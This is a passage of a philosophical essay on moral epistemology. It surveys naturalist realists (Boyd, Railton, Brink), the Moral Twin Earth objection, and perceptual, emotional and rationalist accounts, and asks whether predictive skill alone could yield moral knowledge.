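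A naturalist could reply that moral theories, like scientific theories, make predictions when combined with other assumptions. For example, suppose that injustice tends to provoke resistance, and that two theories disagree about whether an institution is unjust. A revolt against the institution would then favour the theory on which it is unjust. This is a fair reply, but it depends on the assumption about injustice. A defender of the other theory can say that people resist whatever hurts them, whether or not it is unjust.

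Someone can therefore use predictive skill to discover moral facts only if those facts affect what she observes, or if she already knows a principle that connects natural facts to moral ones. Harman himself mentioned the second possibility. Given the principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong, seeing the children burn the cat is evidence that they are acting wrongly.

None of this rules out moral knowledge. The investigator had odds of 7 to 3 before she observed anything, and she may have had good reasons for them. But those reasons do not come from Bayes' rule or from skill at prediction.

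### Whether a bridge could be an empirical discovery

Harman thought that naturalists might connect moral facts to observation by showing that moral facts consist of natural ones. Facts about the average American citizen never explain observations of particular Americans, but we have evidence about the average citizen because we can define the term by reference to citizens we observe. Some evaluations seem to work the same way. A good watch keeps accurate time, which anyone can check. Ethics is harder because people's interests conflict. The man in Room 306 has an interest in keeping his organs, the other five patients have an interest in getting them, and nobody can say precisely which interests count and how much. Harman concluded that naturalism might be true but was hard to evaluate.

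Moore argued that goodness cannot be identified with any natural property. His open question argument is that whatever natural property a naturalist proposes, such as promoting human welfare, we can sensibly ask whether something with that property is good. Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, presents the argument as a game. You ask a thoughtful friend what she means by her moral words, and she mentions things like happiness, love and honesty. For each one, a follower of Moore can ask whether it is really good.

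Harman pointed out that an argument like Moore's would "prove" that water is not H2O, since someone who doesn't know chemistry can sensibly ask whether it is. At most, Moore's argument shows that "good" does not *mean* the same as any description of a natural property. Sturgeon (2006), in *Ethical Naturalism*, also replied that two terms with different meanings can refer to the same property.

Even if a bridge could be discovered empirically, we need to know what evidence would support it. McPherson (2016), in *Naturalistic Moral Realism, Rationalism, and Non-Fundamental Epistemology*, observes that two people can share plenty of information about two political candidates and still disagree about which one it is right to support. It is not clear what further information would show whether some form of utilitarianism is true. He contrasts this with chess, where we often do not know the best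 move but know that enough computing power would find it. McPherson is a naturalist and thinks naturalists can answer the challenge, but he is right that moral inquiry looks much more like armchair reasoning than naturalism would lead one to expect.

### Boyd on goodness and reflective equilibrium

Richard Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, begins his answer by arguing that scientists never test a theory without presuppositions. They use the theories they already accept to decide which instruments to trust, which experiments to run and which new ideas are plausible enough to pursue. Better theories lead to better instruments, which lead to better theories. Boyd thinks this works only because the accepted theories are approximately true.

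Boyd thinks moral intuitions can be trained judgements, like what scientists call physical intuition. After years of learning theory and working in laboratories, a physicist gets a feel for problems that she cannot fully put into words. Her hunches are reliable because her training rests on theories that are roughly right. If moral intuitions work the same way, they depend on a good tradition as well as on the thinker's own understanding.

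Moral philosophers improve such judgements by a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. They adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. For example, someone who accepts the principle about saving five rather than one may revise it after thinking about Room 306. Critics say that a method that starts from our opinions can only make them more consistent. Boyd replies that scientists also move back and forth between theories, methods and observations, and nobody concludes that they are only making their opinions more consistent.

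But Boyd accepts that the method would lead to the truth only if some of the moral beliefs we began with were approximately true. They need not have been very close. Seventeenth-century scientists who thought that matter consists of tiny particles were wrong about a great deal, but they were right enough to make progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral epistemology mentions the worry that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. This is a worry about bad starting points. A slave-owning society could probably make its principles and judgements fit together quite well. To correct its mistakes, it would need some evidence that its opinions did not determine.

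Boyd thinks it could get this evidence because people can observe goodness, at least indirectly. He compares goodness to health, which consists of many properties that tend to occur together and sustain one another. Human goods probably include friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. In moderation these goods support each other, and arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy and education help to keep them together. Boyd identifies moral goodness with this cluster of goods and the mechanisms that unify it. An action or policy is good to the extent that it promotes them. As with health, there will be borderline cases that no amount of information could settle.

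On this account people discover moral facts partly through political experiments. Boyd thinks that nobody could have understood how democracy supports the other goods before the first limited democracies existed, and that people could see how deeply wrong slavery was only after this experience. His view makes moral knowledge depend on history as well as ability, since even a brilliant thinker in an ancient city might have lacked the data.

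Someone who is very good at predicting people and societies would be well placed to learn which goods support one another, but she might not know that this cluster of goods is what goodness is. Boyd's theory of reference is meant to show how she could find out. Roughly, he thinks a word refers to a property if causal connections between the two tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of the property. "Water" referred to H2O long before anyone knew any chemistry, because H2O was what people were drinking and talking about. If human goods have influenced our use of "good" in this way, then finding out what goodness is becomes another scientific problem, which a good enough investigator could solve by studying how we came to use the word as we do.

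Boyd also thinks that sympathy helps people find out what is good. We usually learn how well other people are doing, and anticipate what would help or hurt them, by imagining ourselves in their place. Someone without sympathy would therefore have trouble knowing what is good as well as caring about it. This seems plausible for humans, but a mind that could predict people's needs in some other way might get the same information without sympathy.

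### Railton and the thirsty traveller

Peter Railton gives prediction an even more direct role in *Moral Realism* (1986), where he holds that moral inquiry is "of a piece with empirical inquiry". He starts with what is good for a single person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse, while water or clear soda would make him feel better.

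To find out what is good for Lonnie, we imagine a version of him who knows everything about his body and circumstances, and ask what this informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to do. He would want him to drink water. We don't ask what the informed Lonnie would want for himself, because the actual Lonnie might need things, such as a phrasebook, that are useless to someone who already knows everything. Facts about Lonnie's body make it true that the informed Lonnie would want him to drink water, so what is good for Lonnie does not depend on what he currently wants or believes.

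Lonnie can also learn what is good for him without any theory. In a passage that Atheist Ethicist (2016) quotes, Lonnie tries a lime-flavoured soda, then drinks clear liquids whenever he feels ill on later trips, and regularly feels better. Eventually he wants them for their own sake and dislikes milk. Here a fact about value does affect what we observe. If clear liquids are good for Lonnie, he is more likely to feel better after drinking them and to end up wanting them.

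Railton extends the idea from one person to everyone. On his account, the morally right arrangements are those that people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. Societies can also learn something about what is right from feedback, since members of a group whose interests an institution neglects are likely to become discontented and press for change. But Railton recognises that a group with little power may suffer for centuries without producing much pressure, so a society can be stable even when it is badly unjust.

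If Railton is right about what rightness is, a very good predictor could do most of what moral knowledge requires. She would be good at working out what Lonnie would want if he knew more, because that means predicting how a person would react under unusual conditions. She would then have to combine everyone's interests, counting them equally. But she could not learn that rightness requires counting them equally just by predicting what people would want. That requirement is part of Railton's account of rightness. He does not claim to prove the account, and asks us to judge whether it is more plausible and useful than a sceptic's.

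Railton also separates knowing what is right from caring about it. He imagines a man called Knave, named after Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats and steals whenever it suits him. Knave understands justice perfectly well. He can tell just people from those who only seem just, and he takes the difference into account in his schemes. When someone tells him that his attitude is unjust, he agrees and asks why that should matter to him. If Knave is possible, moral knowledge does not require moral motivation.

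Instrumental rationality also doesn't guarantee knowledge of any kind. Whether forming true beliefs serves a person's ends depends on what those ends are. Someone who wanted above all to keep his religious faith might have good instrumental reasons to avoid reliable methods of inquiry. Railton therefore ties knowledge to the reliability of a person's methods rather than to whether they serve his purposes.

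### Brink on coherence

David Brink, another naturalist, defended a coherence theory of moral knowledge in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). He thinks that no belief is self-evident, and that a moral belief is justified by how well it fits with all of one's other beliefs, including those about psychology, society and what a person is. For example, whether it is fair to burden a child for the sake of the adult she will become depends partly on whether the child and the adult are the same person.

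Brink gives more initial weight to considered moral beliefs than to other moral opinions. People form considered beliefs when they are well informed, free of obvious bias, and imagining everyone's interests impartially. An angry person's snap judgement about the man who insulted him would not qualify.

The usual objection to coherence theories is that a set of beliefs can be coherent and still be false. Brink can answer that coherence is a more demanding standard than it first appears, because the set must include beliefs about how we form our beliefs and when we can trust them. A racist whose views are otherwise consistent may find that they depend on claims about biology that he has no good reason to accept, or on a habit of ignoring certain people's testimony. Still, Moore and Ross disagreed even though both had very coherent views. One of them might have found an inconsistency if he had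 examined his views for long enough, but nothing guarantees it.

In terms of Bayes' rule, Brink helps explain where the odds of 7 to 3 come from. An investigator starts out more confident in the theory that fits better with her other beliefs. How much this helps depends on how good those beliefs are.

The skills that the three accounts require overlap, but they are not the same:

| Account | What moral facts are about | Skills it demands |
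|---|---|---|
| Boyd | A cluster of human goods that support one another | Studying people and societies; drawing on a partly true moral tradition; reflective equilibrium; sympathy, at least for humans |
| Railton | What informed people would approve of, counting everyone's interests equally | Predicting what people would want if they knew more; learning from feedback; combining interests impartially |
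| Brink | Natural facts, probably including many about human welfare | Finding conflicts among a great many beliefs; imagining other people's interests impartially; judging when one's own beliefs are reliable |

A good social scientist has many of these skills. Whether she has impartiality is less obvious, because the word can mean either of two abilities. One is the ability to work out what a policy would look like if everyone's interests counted equally. A social scientist can do this, just as she can work out what the policy would look like if only the king's interests counted. The other is the ability to see that counting everyone's interests equally is what matters morally, which may require a further skill.

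### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published an objection to Boyd's bridge. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". When they say "Water is not H2O", they don't contradict our chemists, because their word refers to XYZ.

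Horgan and Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "good" and "right" much as we do, to praise people and decide how to act, but a different natural property regulates their use of the words. Suppose our use of "right" tracks what has the best consequences, while theirs tracks conformity to certain rules, including a strict rule against lying. A visitor from Moral Twin Earth says it would not be right to tell the frightened patient that her operation is safe, and someone on Earth says it would be.

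If moral words worked like "water", the visitor and the Earthling would each be saying something true about a different property, and so would not be disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly the wrong result. The two seem to disagree about whether the doctor should lie, and they would not stop if a linguist explained that different properties regulate their words. So it seems that "right" does not simply refer to whatever property regulates our use of it.

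The objection matters for the skills because the visitor's community may be as good at inquiry as ours. Its members may predict as well as we do, run political experiments and reach a reflective equilibrium. Each community steadily learns more about the property its own words track. If they really disagree, at least one of them is making a systematic mistake, and the methods Boyd describes would not reveal which. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* quotes Horgan and Timmons as saying that the problem affects "virtually any metaphysically naturalist version of moral realism". Railton's account seems to face it too, because a community's moral words could track what informed people would approve of if they did *not* count everyone's interests equally.

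Some naturalists accept that the two communities are talking about different properties. They say that the visitor and the Earthling still conflict, since one wants the doctor to lie and the other does not, and that we have mistaken this conflict for disagreement about a fact. This view is consistent, but if both have spoken truly, there is no further moral fact about which of them is right, and most people want such a fact from realism.

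A naturalist can also question the Moral Twin Earth story itself. Horgan and Timmons stipulate that the two communities' moral words track different properties, but Boyd thinks reference depends on how people's use of a word develops over time. If the people on Moral Twin Earth have needs like ours, perhaps they would gradually learn from experience to relax their rule against lying to the sick, or we would learn to be stricter. The two communities would then have been investigating the same thing all along. That may be true of many real disagreements between cultures. But the reply works only if inquiry would lead the two communities to agree, and Horgan and Timmons can describe a community for which it would not.

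McPherson's version of naturalism, which he calls joint-carving moral realism, suggests another answer. Some properties are more significant than others, in that they mark more important divisions in the world. Being green, for example, is more significant than being green until 2050 and blue afterwards, and this is one reason to think that "green" refers to the first. If one especially significant moral property roughly fits how both communities talk, perhaps both are referring to it, and they really do disagree. This would explain how they can disagree, but not how to resolve the disagreement. Scientific skill might identify the property if it is significant because it helps to explain what happens, but if it is significant because it matters for how we should live, identifying it seems to take moral judgement.

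*Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* defends an Aristotelian reply, on which "good" always means good as a thing of some kind, as a good knife is one that cuts well. Moral goodness is then the goodness of a human being. On this view, two human communities could give different answers to the same question about the same kind of creature. To answer it correctly, they would have to know what makes a human life go well, and Aristotelians generally think this takes a good upbringing as well as a good knowledge of biology.

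I find it hard to see how any of these replies could make prediction sufficient for moral knowledge.

Horgan and Timmons add that people on Moral Twin Earth feel more guilt and less sympathy than we do, which is why their moral words came to track different properties than ours do. If Boyd is right that sympathy helps people find out what is good, the Twin Earthers may be less able to do so. But they could say that our weaker sense of guilt puts us at a similar disadvantage, and neither community could settle the matter by making better predictions.

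## Realists on perception, emotion and practical wisdom

Forecasting alone cannot teach anyone that everyone's interests matter equally, and Aristotle's view helps explain why. He thought that finding the means to a goal and knowing which goals are worth having are different abilities, and that people acquire the second through upbringing and experience. Some later realists have compared this second ability to eyesight, and others have traced it to emotion. If any of these views is right, the doctor could foresee every effect of her lie and still not know whether to tell it.

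### Aristotle on cleverness

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to hit whatever target we set ourselves. We praise it when the target is noble and call it "mere smartness" when the target is bad. Cleverness in this sense is nearly the same as instrumental rationality. Practical wisdom is the trained ability to see what matters in a situation and what it calls for. It includes cleverness, since good intentions achieve little without it, but a practically wise person must also be right about what to aim at.

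Aristotle thought that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Reasoning about what to do has to start from a view of what is best, and he thought that only good people are right about that, because wickedness deceives us about it. A clever bad man may deliberate correctly in the sense that he works out how to get what he wants, but what he gets is a great evil.

Practical wisdom also takes time. Aristotle observed that young people can excel at geometry, but that nobody expects them to be practically wise, because they have not met enough particular cases. Someone who knows only that chicken is healthy is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that light meats are healthy but not which meats are light. At some point reasoning stops and one has to perceive what kind of case this is, which Aristotle compared to seeing that a figure is a triangle. He advised listening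 to experienced people even when they cannot prove what they say, because experience has taught them to perceive such things.

On this account, the doctor needs an upbringing that taught her to care about honesty and other people's fear, and enough experience with frightened patients to tell what this one is really asking. A brilliant student in her first week on the ward would probably lack that experience, however well her parents had raised her.

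A superb forecaster could easily meet Aristotle's requirement of experience, since she presumably learned to forecast by studying a great many cases. She would fail his requirement of goodness if her goals were bad, but his support for that requirement is weak. He is clearly right that people who profit from injustice tend to persuade themselves that it is just, but this is a fact about humans and may not hold for every mind. Railton's Knave, who cheats people and cheerfully agrees that it is unjust, seems possible. Aristotle could answer that Knave knows which acts are unjust but does not know that a just life is the best one. Knave would then have some moral knowledge but lack the part that Aristotle cared about most.

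### Murdoch on attention

Iris Murdoch, in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), describes a mother who thinks that her son has married beneath him. The mother finds her daughter-in-law undignified and tiresomely juvenile, though she always behaves perfectly towards her. Then she begins to suspect that she herself is snobbish and jealous, and she tries to look again. She gradually comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch calls this effort attention, by which she means a just and loving way of looking at an individual person. She thinks self-centred fantasy is what usually prevents it.

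The doctor has fantasies of her own. Frightened patients are tiring, and it is pleasant to be the one who reassures them. If she wants to get home, she may tell herself that a convenient lie is a kind one. To attend to the patient, she would have to notice this wish and set it aside.

Murdoch means more by attention than freedom from bias. A forecaster without vanity or jealousy would have less to set aside, but a security camera has no vanity either, and it does not attend to anyone. It is hard to say exactly what else attention requires. If it is love, love can mislead too, and perhaps the mother now sees her daughter-in-law too favourably for her son's sake. "Undignified" and "spontaneous" can fit exactly the same behaviour, so even a complete record of how the young woman behaves might not settle which description is fair.

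### McDowell's argument that moral knowledge outruns rules

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, takes from Murdoch the idea that selfish fantasy distorts our view of ethical reality. He argues that a virtuous person knows something that nobody can write down. With kindness as the example of a virtue, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A kind person reliably does what kindness requires, and does it because the situation requires it. So she must be able to tell when it does.
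2. Being able to tell this reliably is a kind of knowledge.
3. If this knowledge consisted of rules, anyone could get the right answer in every case by applying them mechanically.
4. However carefully we draw up the rules, cases will arise in which applying them mechanically gives the wrong answer.
5. So this knowledge does not consist of rules.

The first premise separates a kind person from a lioness defending her cubs, who acts from instinct. The kind person need only see that something is "the thing to do", and does not need the concept of kindness. The second premise assumes that there is something to get right, which a realist can accept but an expressivist would dispute. McDowell adds that kindness cannot work alone. Sometimes what matters is that one person has a right, not that another will be upset, and someone who could not tell when this is so would not be truly kind. He concludes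 that the virtues are a single sensitivity. *Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* likewise argues that practical wisdom, on Aristotle's account, must be the unity of the ethical virtues.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which McDowell supports mainly by appeal to how things look to "an unprejudiced eye". The doctor's case makes it plausible. She might adopt a rule against deceiving patients unless the truth would frighten them badly. The rule permits the lie, but then she remembers that this patient may want to telephone her estranged son. She can add an exception for patients with something important to do tonight, but then she must say what counts as important.

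McDowell says that the mechanical result would *strike one* as wrong, but his argument works only if it *is* wrong. A utilitarian can reply that producing as much happiness as possible is a perfectly good rule, and that our discomfort with some of its results is a mistake. McDowell suggests in a note that utilitarianism appeals to people who cannot bear to be without a decision procedure. That may be true of some utilitarians, but it does not show that their rule is false. Ross took a position in between, that we can write down the basic duties but not how much each weighs in a given case. The doctor's trouble with exceptions fits his view as well as it fits McDowell's.

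McDowell uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that a person who cannot state her rule is not being consistent, and so does not know anything. Someone learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, until after 1000 he writes 1004, 1008, and insists that he is carrying on as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 was compatible with his later going wrong. Stating the rule would not have prevented the mistake, since he could have said "I'm adding 2 each time". Most of us continue the series in the same way because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgement is not specially defective for depending on it too. This is a good defence of the idea that knowledge can go beyond rules, but it does not support the claim that moral knowledge actually does.

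The virtuous person relies on a sense of which fact matters most instead of a rule book. McDowell imagines someone who could go to a pleasant party or stay and comfort a friend in trouble. She is aware of both facts, and if she has a good character, she sees her friend's trouble as the one to act on. He thinks the trouble silences the party rather than merely outweighing it, so that she no longer sees the party as any reason to leave. This seems right about temptations but is less convincing about the doctor. If she decides to tell the truth, her patient's sleepless night is still a reason she had for lying, and she may well regret it.

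McDowell also thinks that anyone who fully shared the virtuous person's view of a situation would act on it. If someone sees what to do but does something else, a contrary desire has clouded their view. On this account, a tired doctor who knows that she should go back and talk to her patient, but goes home, does not see this as clearly as she might. That may be right, but if the only evidence of the clouding is that she went home, the claim is close to true by definition. McDowell says he means only to show that we should not dismiss the idea out of hand.

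A critic may say that this so-called perception consists of an awareness of ordinary facts and a desire. McDowell asks which desire it would be. Concern for her friends explains why someone might comfort a friend, but not why she saw that as the thing to do tonight. Her whole conception of how to live would explain it, but we cannot say what that conception is without describing how she sees particular cases. A subtler critic could accept this and still say that we see situations in these ways only because of what we happen to care about. McDowell says he cannot deal with this objection properly in the article.

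McDowell's argument against rules does not by itself exclude a superb forecaster. He notes that pupils learn to go on correctly from a few examples and some talk about them, without anyone stating a principle. A forecaster who had studied thousands of decisions by good doctors might likewise predict the next one without a rule. To exclude her, McDowell needs his further claim that one can understand a virtuous person's outlook only from within, though he allows in a note that someone outside a way of thinking might appreciate it if her own is similar enough. So his doctor must be able to see the patient's situation as a good person would, which requires virtue or something fairly close to it.

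### Seeing that an act is wrong

McDowell calls this sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity". Other realists, such as Robert Audi, take the comparison with eyesight more literally. Audi thinks we perceive that an act is wrong by perceiving the features that make it wrong, somewhat as we see that a man is angry by seeing his face, so wrongness need not have a look of its own, as red does, for us to perceive it.

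Werner (2023), in *Toward a Perceptual Solution to Epistemological Objections to Nonnaturalism*, defends the view that most moral agents have some moral beliefs they are justified in holding without inferring them from anything, and that perceptual experiences representing things as good or bad justify these beliefs. In his example, Norma sees a cat on fire. The cat's suffering looks bad to her, and she does not have to work out that it is.

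The natural objection is that Norma sees only fur, flames and movement and infers the rest with the help of a principle about suffering. If badness is a non-natural property, it is usually supposed to have no effects, including on the eyes, so it is hard to understand how anyone could see it.

Werner replies that this standard would rule out too much. Many philosophers think we can see a gap in a row of coins, that a cup is something we could pick up, or that someone is angry. A gap is an absence, and it is doubtful that absences cause anything. Werner proposes the weaker requirement that either the property or the features through which we perceive it must help cause the experience. Badness meets this requirement because the flames and the writhing help cause Norma's experience. Sarah McGrath replies instead that even if badness never appears in visual experience, Norma might know by looking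 that the cat's suffering is bad. Similarly, a philosopher who thought that we strictly see only patches of colour would still have to admit that we know by looking that there is a tree in the room.

These replies show that moral perception is possible, but not that it happens. Werner acknowledges that his causal requirement is necessary but not sufficient. His cases also differ from Norma's, because you can put a coin in a gap to check that you really saw one, and pick up the cup to check that it can be picked up, but no such test would show that Norma really saw badness.

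Werner raises a version of this problem. Ghost hunters' meters reliably measure electromagnetic fields, but this does not make them reliable about ghosts. Similarly, Norma's eyes might be reliable about cats but not about badness. Werner answers that something must make her experience an experience *of* badness, and that on many theories of how experiences represent things, this would connect it to badness itself. The connection would help explain why such experiences are reliable, if they are. He acknowledges that this answer depends on a theory of representation that nobody has yet worked out.

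Perceivers also disagree about what is bad. A lover of bullfighting and an animal rights campaigner can both see the same bullfight clearly and judge it differently. If badness can be seen, at least one of them needs some kind of training to perceive it. Werner allows that some moral experiences justify a belief only in someone who already has other justified moral beliefs. He claims only that some moral experiences can justify a belief without them.

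The doctor can look at her patient's terror and see that it is bad, which helps with one side of her decision. Perception helps less with the other side, because she has not told the lie yet and so has no deceit to see. She can imagine telling it, but if it then seems wrong to her, that is much more like having an intuition than like seeing a burning cat. Perhaps she can recognise that the imagined lie is wrong because she has seen real lies, such as a colleague's, that looked wrong.

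### Emotions as a source of moral knowledge

Norma would presumably also be horrified, and some realists think that she recognizes through her horror that the cat's suffering is bad. Christine Tappolet holds that emotions are perceptions of value, so that fear presents something as fearsome much as sight presents a ball as red. Sabine Roeser combines a similar idea with intuitionism and thinks that typical moral intuitions are emotions.

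*The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* examines what emotion might add to knowledge. It borrows a case from Alison Hills, in which Eleanor enjoys eating meat until her trustworthy friend Mary tells her that it is wrong. Eleanor believes her and so knows that it is wrong, but she does not understand this as Mary does. According to Hills, the difference is that Mary can follow an explanation of why eating meat is wrong, put it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about similar cases. None of these abilities requires emotion, so if Hills is right, a mind without feelings could have moral understanding.

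The article objects that conscious understanding cannot consist in having the abilities, since Mary still has them when she is asleep. Nor can it consist in using them, because Mary might simply reflect that eating meat is wrong, without explaining or inferring anything, and still consciously understand it. The article proposes that her conscious understanding is a feeling. We can know that the sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the earth and not take it in until we see a football next to an apple seed. Similarly, Mary feels dismay from having seen a factory farm, and Eleanor lacks that feeling.

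On this account, someone grasps that a particular act is wrong to the extent that she has a fitting emotion of the right strength about it. To grasp a general truth such as "lying is wrong", she must be disposed to have such emotions about the lies she becomes aware of. She must also respond properly to exceptions. If she is outraged when her friends lie to her about a surprise party, she has not quite understood what is wrong with lying.

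Hills can probably answer the argument about sleep. Someone who silently reads a sentence understands it consciously without paraphrasing it, yet it is natural to explain her understanding by what she could do with the sentence if asked. The article already objects that Hills would need an independent reason to distinguish conscious understanding from the exercise of the abilities, but the example of reading seems to provide one.

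A better argument for the emotional account concerns atrocities. Many people feel that although they know the Holocaust was atrocious, they cannot fully grasp how atrocious it was. We should expect this if grasping it takes an emotion of the right strength, because no human being can feel that much. On Hills's account, grasping it should be easy, since anyone who knows the facts can explain why the Holocaust was atrocious. This supports the emotional account, but people also have trouble grasping very large numbers of apple seeds, so part of the difficulty may come from the scale of the Holocaust rather than its evil.

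The case of an experienced doctor is a difficulty for the emotional account. At sixty, she has seen thousands of frightened patients. Their fear no longer moves her much, but she notices it at once, never lies to them, and explains to her students exactly why she doesn't. The account implies that she understands the wrongness of deceiving patients less well than she did at thirty. It would be more natural to say that she understands it better now, even though she feels it less.

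Critics of the whole approach argue that emotions cannot justify beliefs because they need justification themselves. If a younger doctor says she knows the lie would be wrong because the thought of it makes her feel guilty, a colleague can ask why she feels guilty. She will say that the patient trusts her. The patient's trust then seems to justify her belief, and the guilt seems to add no further justification. People don't have to give a similar reason for why a lemon looks yellow to them. And some guilt justifies nothing, like the guilt about harmless pleasures that a strict upbringing can leave.

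A sentimentalist can reply to the colleague's question that the doctor must already know that the patient trusts her, or her guilt would have no basis, but she need not already have judged that betraying this trust would be wrong. Her guilt may be how she first becomes aware that the trust matters. The guilt then gives her some justification for believing this. She could lose that justification by discovering that the guilt had a disreputable source, just as she could lose her justification for believing that a wall is yellow by discovering that a yellow lamp is shining on it.

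This answers the charge that emotion can never come first, but it does not help the doctor decide which of her emotions to trust. According to the article, an emotion must fit its object, and judging which emotions fit seems to require some prior grasp of the moral facts. Perhaps her guilt only has to be fitting, even if she can't show that it is, much as Copp thinks a reliable judge need not know that she is reliable. But then someone whose guilt is fitting and someone whose guilt is not could feel equally sure, and they would be stuck in the same way as Moore and Ross.

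### Feeling pleasure and pain

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu claims that people form most of their moral beliefs through emotion, as they form beliefs about colour through vision. He thinks we might have trusted emotion as much as vision if emotion had not led people to so many contradictory beliefs. To show how far moral feelings differ between cultures, he uses the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors. The poem treats the hangings as a small part of a happy ending.

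He makes an exception for one belief. Sinhababu (2023), in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, argues as follows:

1. The reliability of a way of forming beliefs is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Introspection, which here means attending to what our experiences are like, is a reliable way of forming the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable unless it starts from moral beliefs that are already true.
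4. So pleasure is probably the only good thing.

Sinhababu says that when you attend to a pleasure, you notice that it is good, just as you notice that your experience of a lemon is bright when you attend to it. You cannot introspect anyone else's pleasure, but if someone else had exactly the same experience as you, their pleasure would be good too, as their experience of the lemon would be bright. Sinhababu uses the same reasoning to argue that displeasure is bad.

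The second premise is the weak one. We know that introspection is reliable mostly because it gets non-moral matters right, such as whether a sound is loud. Sinhababu compares extending it to morality to Galileo turning his telescope from distant things on earth to the moons of Jupiter. But Galileo was still looking for bodies that give off or reflect light, only further away. Introspection shows that pleasure feels good, but this doesn't settle whether it is good that someone feels pleasure. People who think about a torturer enjoying his work often say it is not.

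Sinhababu anticipates this objection and answers it with a theory of what moral feelings represent. He thinks that hope and delight are pleasant and accurately represent things that share their pleasantness, so pleasure is what they accurately represent. If that theory is true, introspecting pleasure is a way of detecting goodness. But nobody learns the theory by introspection, and someone who did not already accept it could attend to her pleasures without learning that they were morally good. Like Sturgeon, Sinhababu uses the comparison with water and H2O, and he accepts that someone can know that a thing is present under one description without being able to know it under another.

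Non-naturalists have a more direct problem with the argument. In an essay against what he calls "meta-ethical hedonism", Carlsmith points out that they take the value of pleasure to be something further than the pleasure itself, so even perfect acquaintance with the pleasure would not explain how we have access to its value.

These objections don't rule out a weaker claim, that how pain feels is evidence for the moral belief that pain is bad. The feeling of severe pain gives a person a reason to hold this belief, and that reason seems stronger than most philosophical arguments. It doesn't prove the belief, though, or support the claim that nothing else matters.

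On Sinhababu's view, the doctor must have felt something like fear and relief to know what is at stake for her patient. Beyond that, she mostly needs foresight to work out whether the lie would produce more pleasure and less displeasure overall, including any distress if the patient finds out. The deceit has no moral weight in itself. Someone who could feel pleasure and pain and predict consequences well would therefore have nearly all the skills required, whereas Aristotle would think that person still had almost everything to learn.

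### Whether description or testimony could replace feeling

Sinhababu also claims that people incapable of moral feelings, such as guilt or hope, would struggle to grasp what is right or good, much as someone who has never seen yellow struggles to grasp what that colour is.

That claim is about full understanding, and knowledge often requires less. A person blind from birth can know that lemons are yellow because people have told her, and can use this knowledge to order the right paint. Similarly, a mind without feelings could learn from others that pain is bad. It could tell from people's behaviour and bodies who is in pain, and infer that setting fire to a cat is wrong. Eleanor's case supports this, since she knows what Mary told her even according to the article that makes emotion central to moral grasp.

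Sinhababu thinks that testimony about morality is reliable only if what the witnesses say is true, so some of them, or the people they learned from, must have had the feelings. Feeling is then necessary for a community to have moral knowledge, but not for each member to have it. Aristotle considered a similar arrangement when he asked why we should not just obey wise people, as we follow medical advice without studying medicine. He answered that a good person must choose good acts for their own sake. That is a reason to want practical wisdom ourselves, but it does not show that someone who takes good advice fails to know what she ought to do.

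Description can also convey a good deal. An astronomer who has never seen the football and the apple seed can still use the figure of 1.3 million. If the patient tells her doctor that the dread is like waiting for an exam result, only much worse and with no way of thinking about anything else, a doctor who has waited for exam results learns something, but she does so by starting from a feeling she has had. A mind that had never felt anything would have no such feeling to start from. Studying humans can't cleanly show what such a mind would miss, because even people born unable to feel physical pain can usually be sad or afraid, and clinical studies of blunted emotion concern people who still feel something.

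A mind that relied only on testimony could correct some of its witnesses' mistakes. If they told it that pain is bad because of how it feels, but that the pain of slaves does not matter, it could ask whether slaves feel pain in the same way and notice that the two claims conflict. It would have more trouble correcting a mistake about the feelings themselves. Perhaps nearly all recovered patients forget how bad the night before their operation was, and report that the pain afterwards was worse. A doctor who has lain awake before her own operation has some reason to doubt them, but one who has never felt dread would have to look for indirect evidence, such as what patients say at the time.

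## Realists who say no special moral faculty is needed

Mackie thought that tracking moral facts would require a special faculty. Many realists reply that people manage without one, but they disagree about what people use instead. Some think we find moral truths with the same power of reason we use in mathematics and logic. Others think that moral knowledge is ordinary knowledge, which we gain by recognising wrong acts when we come across them and by believing what other people tell us. Both groups have to explain how creatures that evolved to survive and reproduce ended up with true moral beliefs, and their explanations have very different implications for minds unlike ours.

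### Moral truths as truths of reason

Derek Parfit thought that moral knowledge need be no more mysterious than mathematical knowledge. Numbers do not affect our senses, but people know that there is no largest prime number because they can follow a proof. Someone who accepts a conclusion because the premises support it is already responding to a reason, and Parfit thought we can also respond to the reason that another person's agony gives us to help. Huemer thinks that ethics starts from the same kind of intellectual seemings as mathematics and logic.

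Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, draw on Sidgwick to defend a view of this kind. They think reason supports impartial concern for everyone's good. Roger Crisp (2025), in an article with the same title, explains that they expect rational beings to converge on the utilitarian principle, other things being equal, if it is true and we can know it a priori, meaning without evidence from experience.

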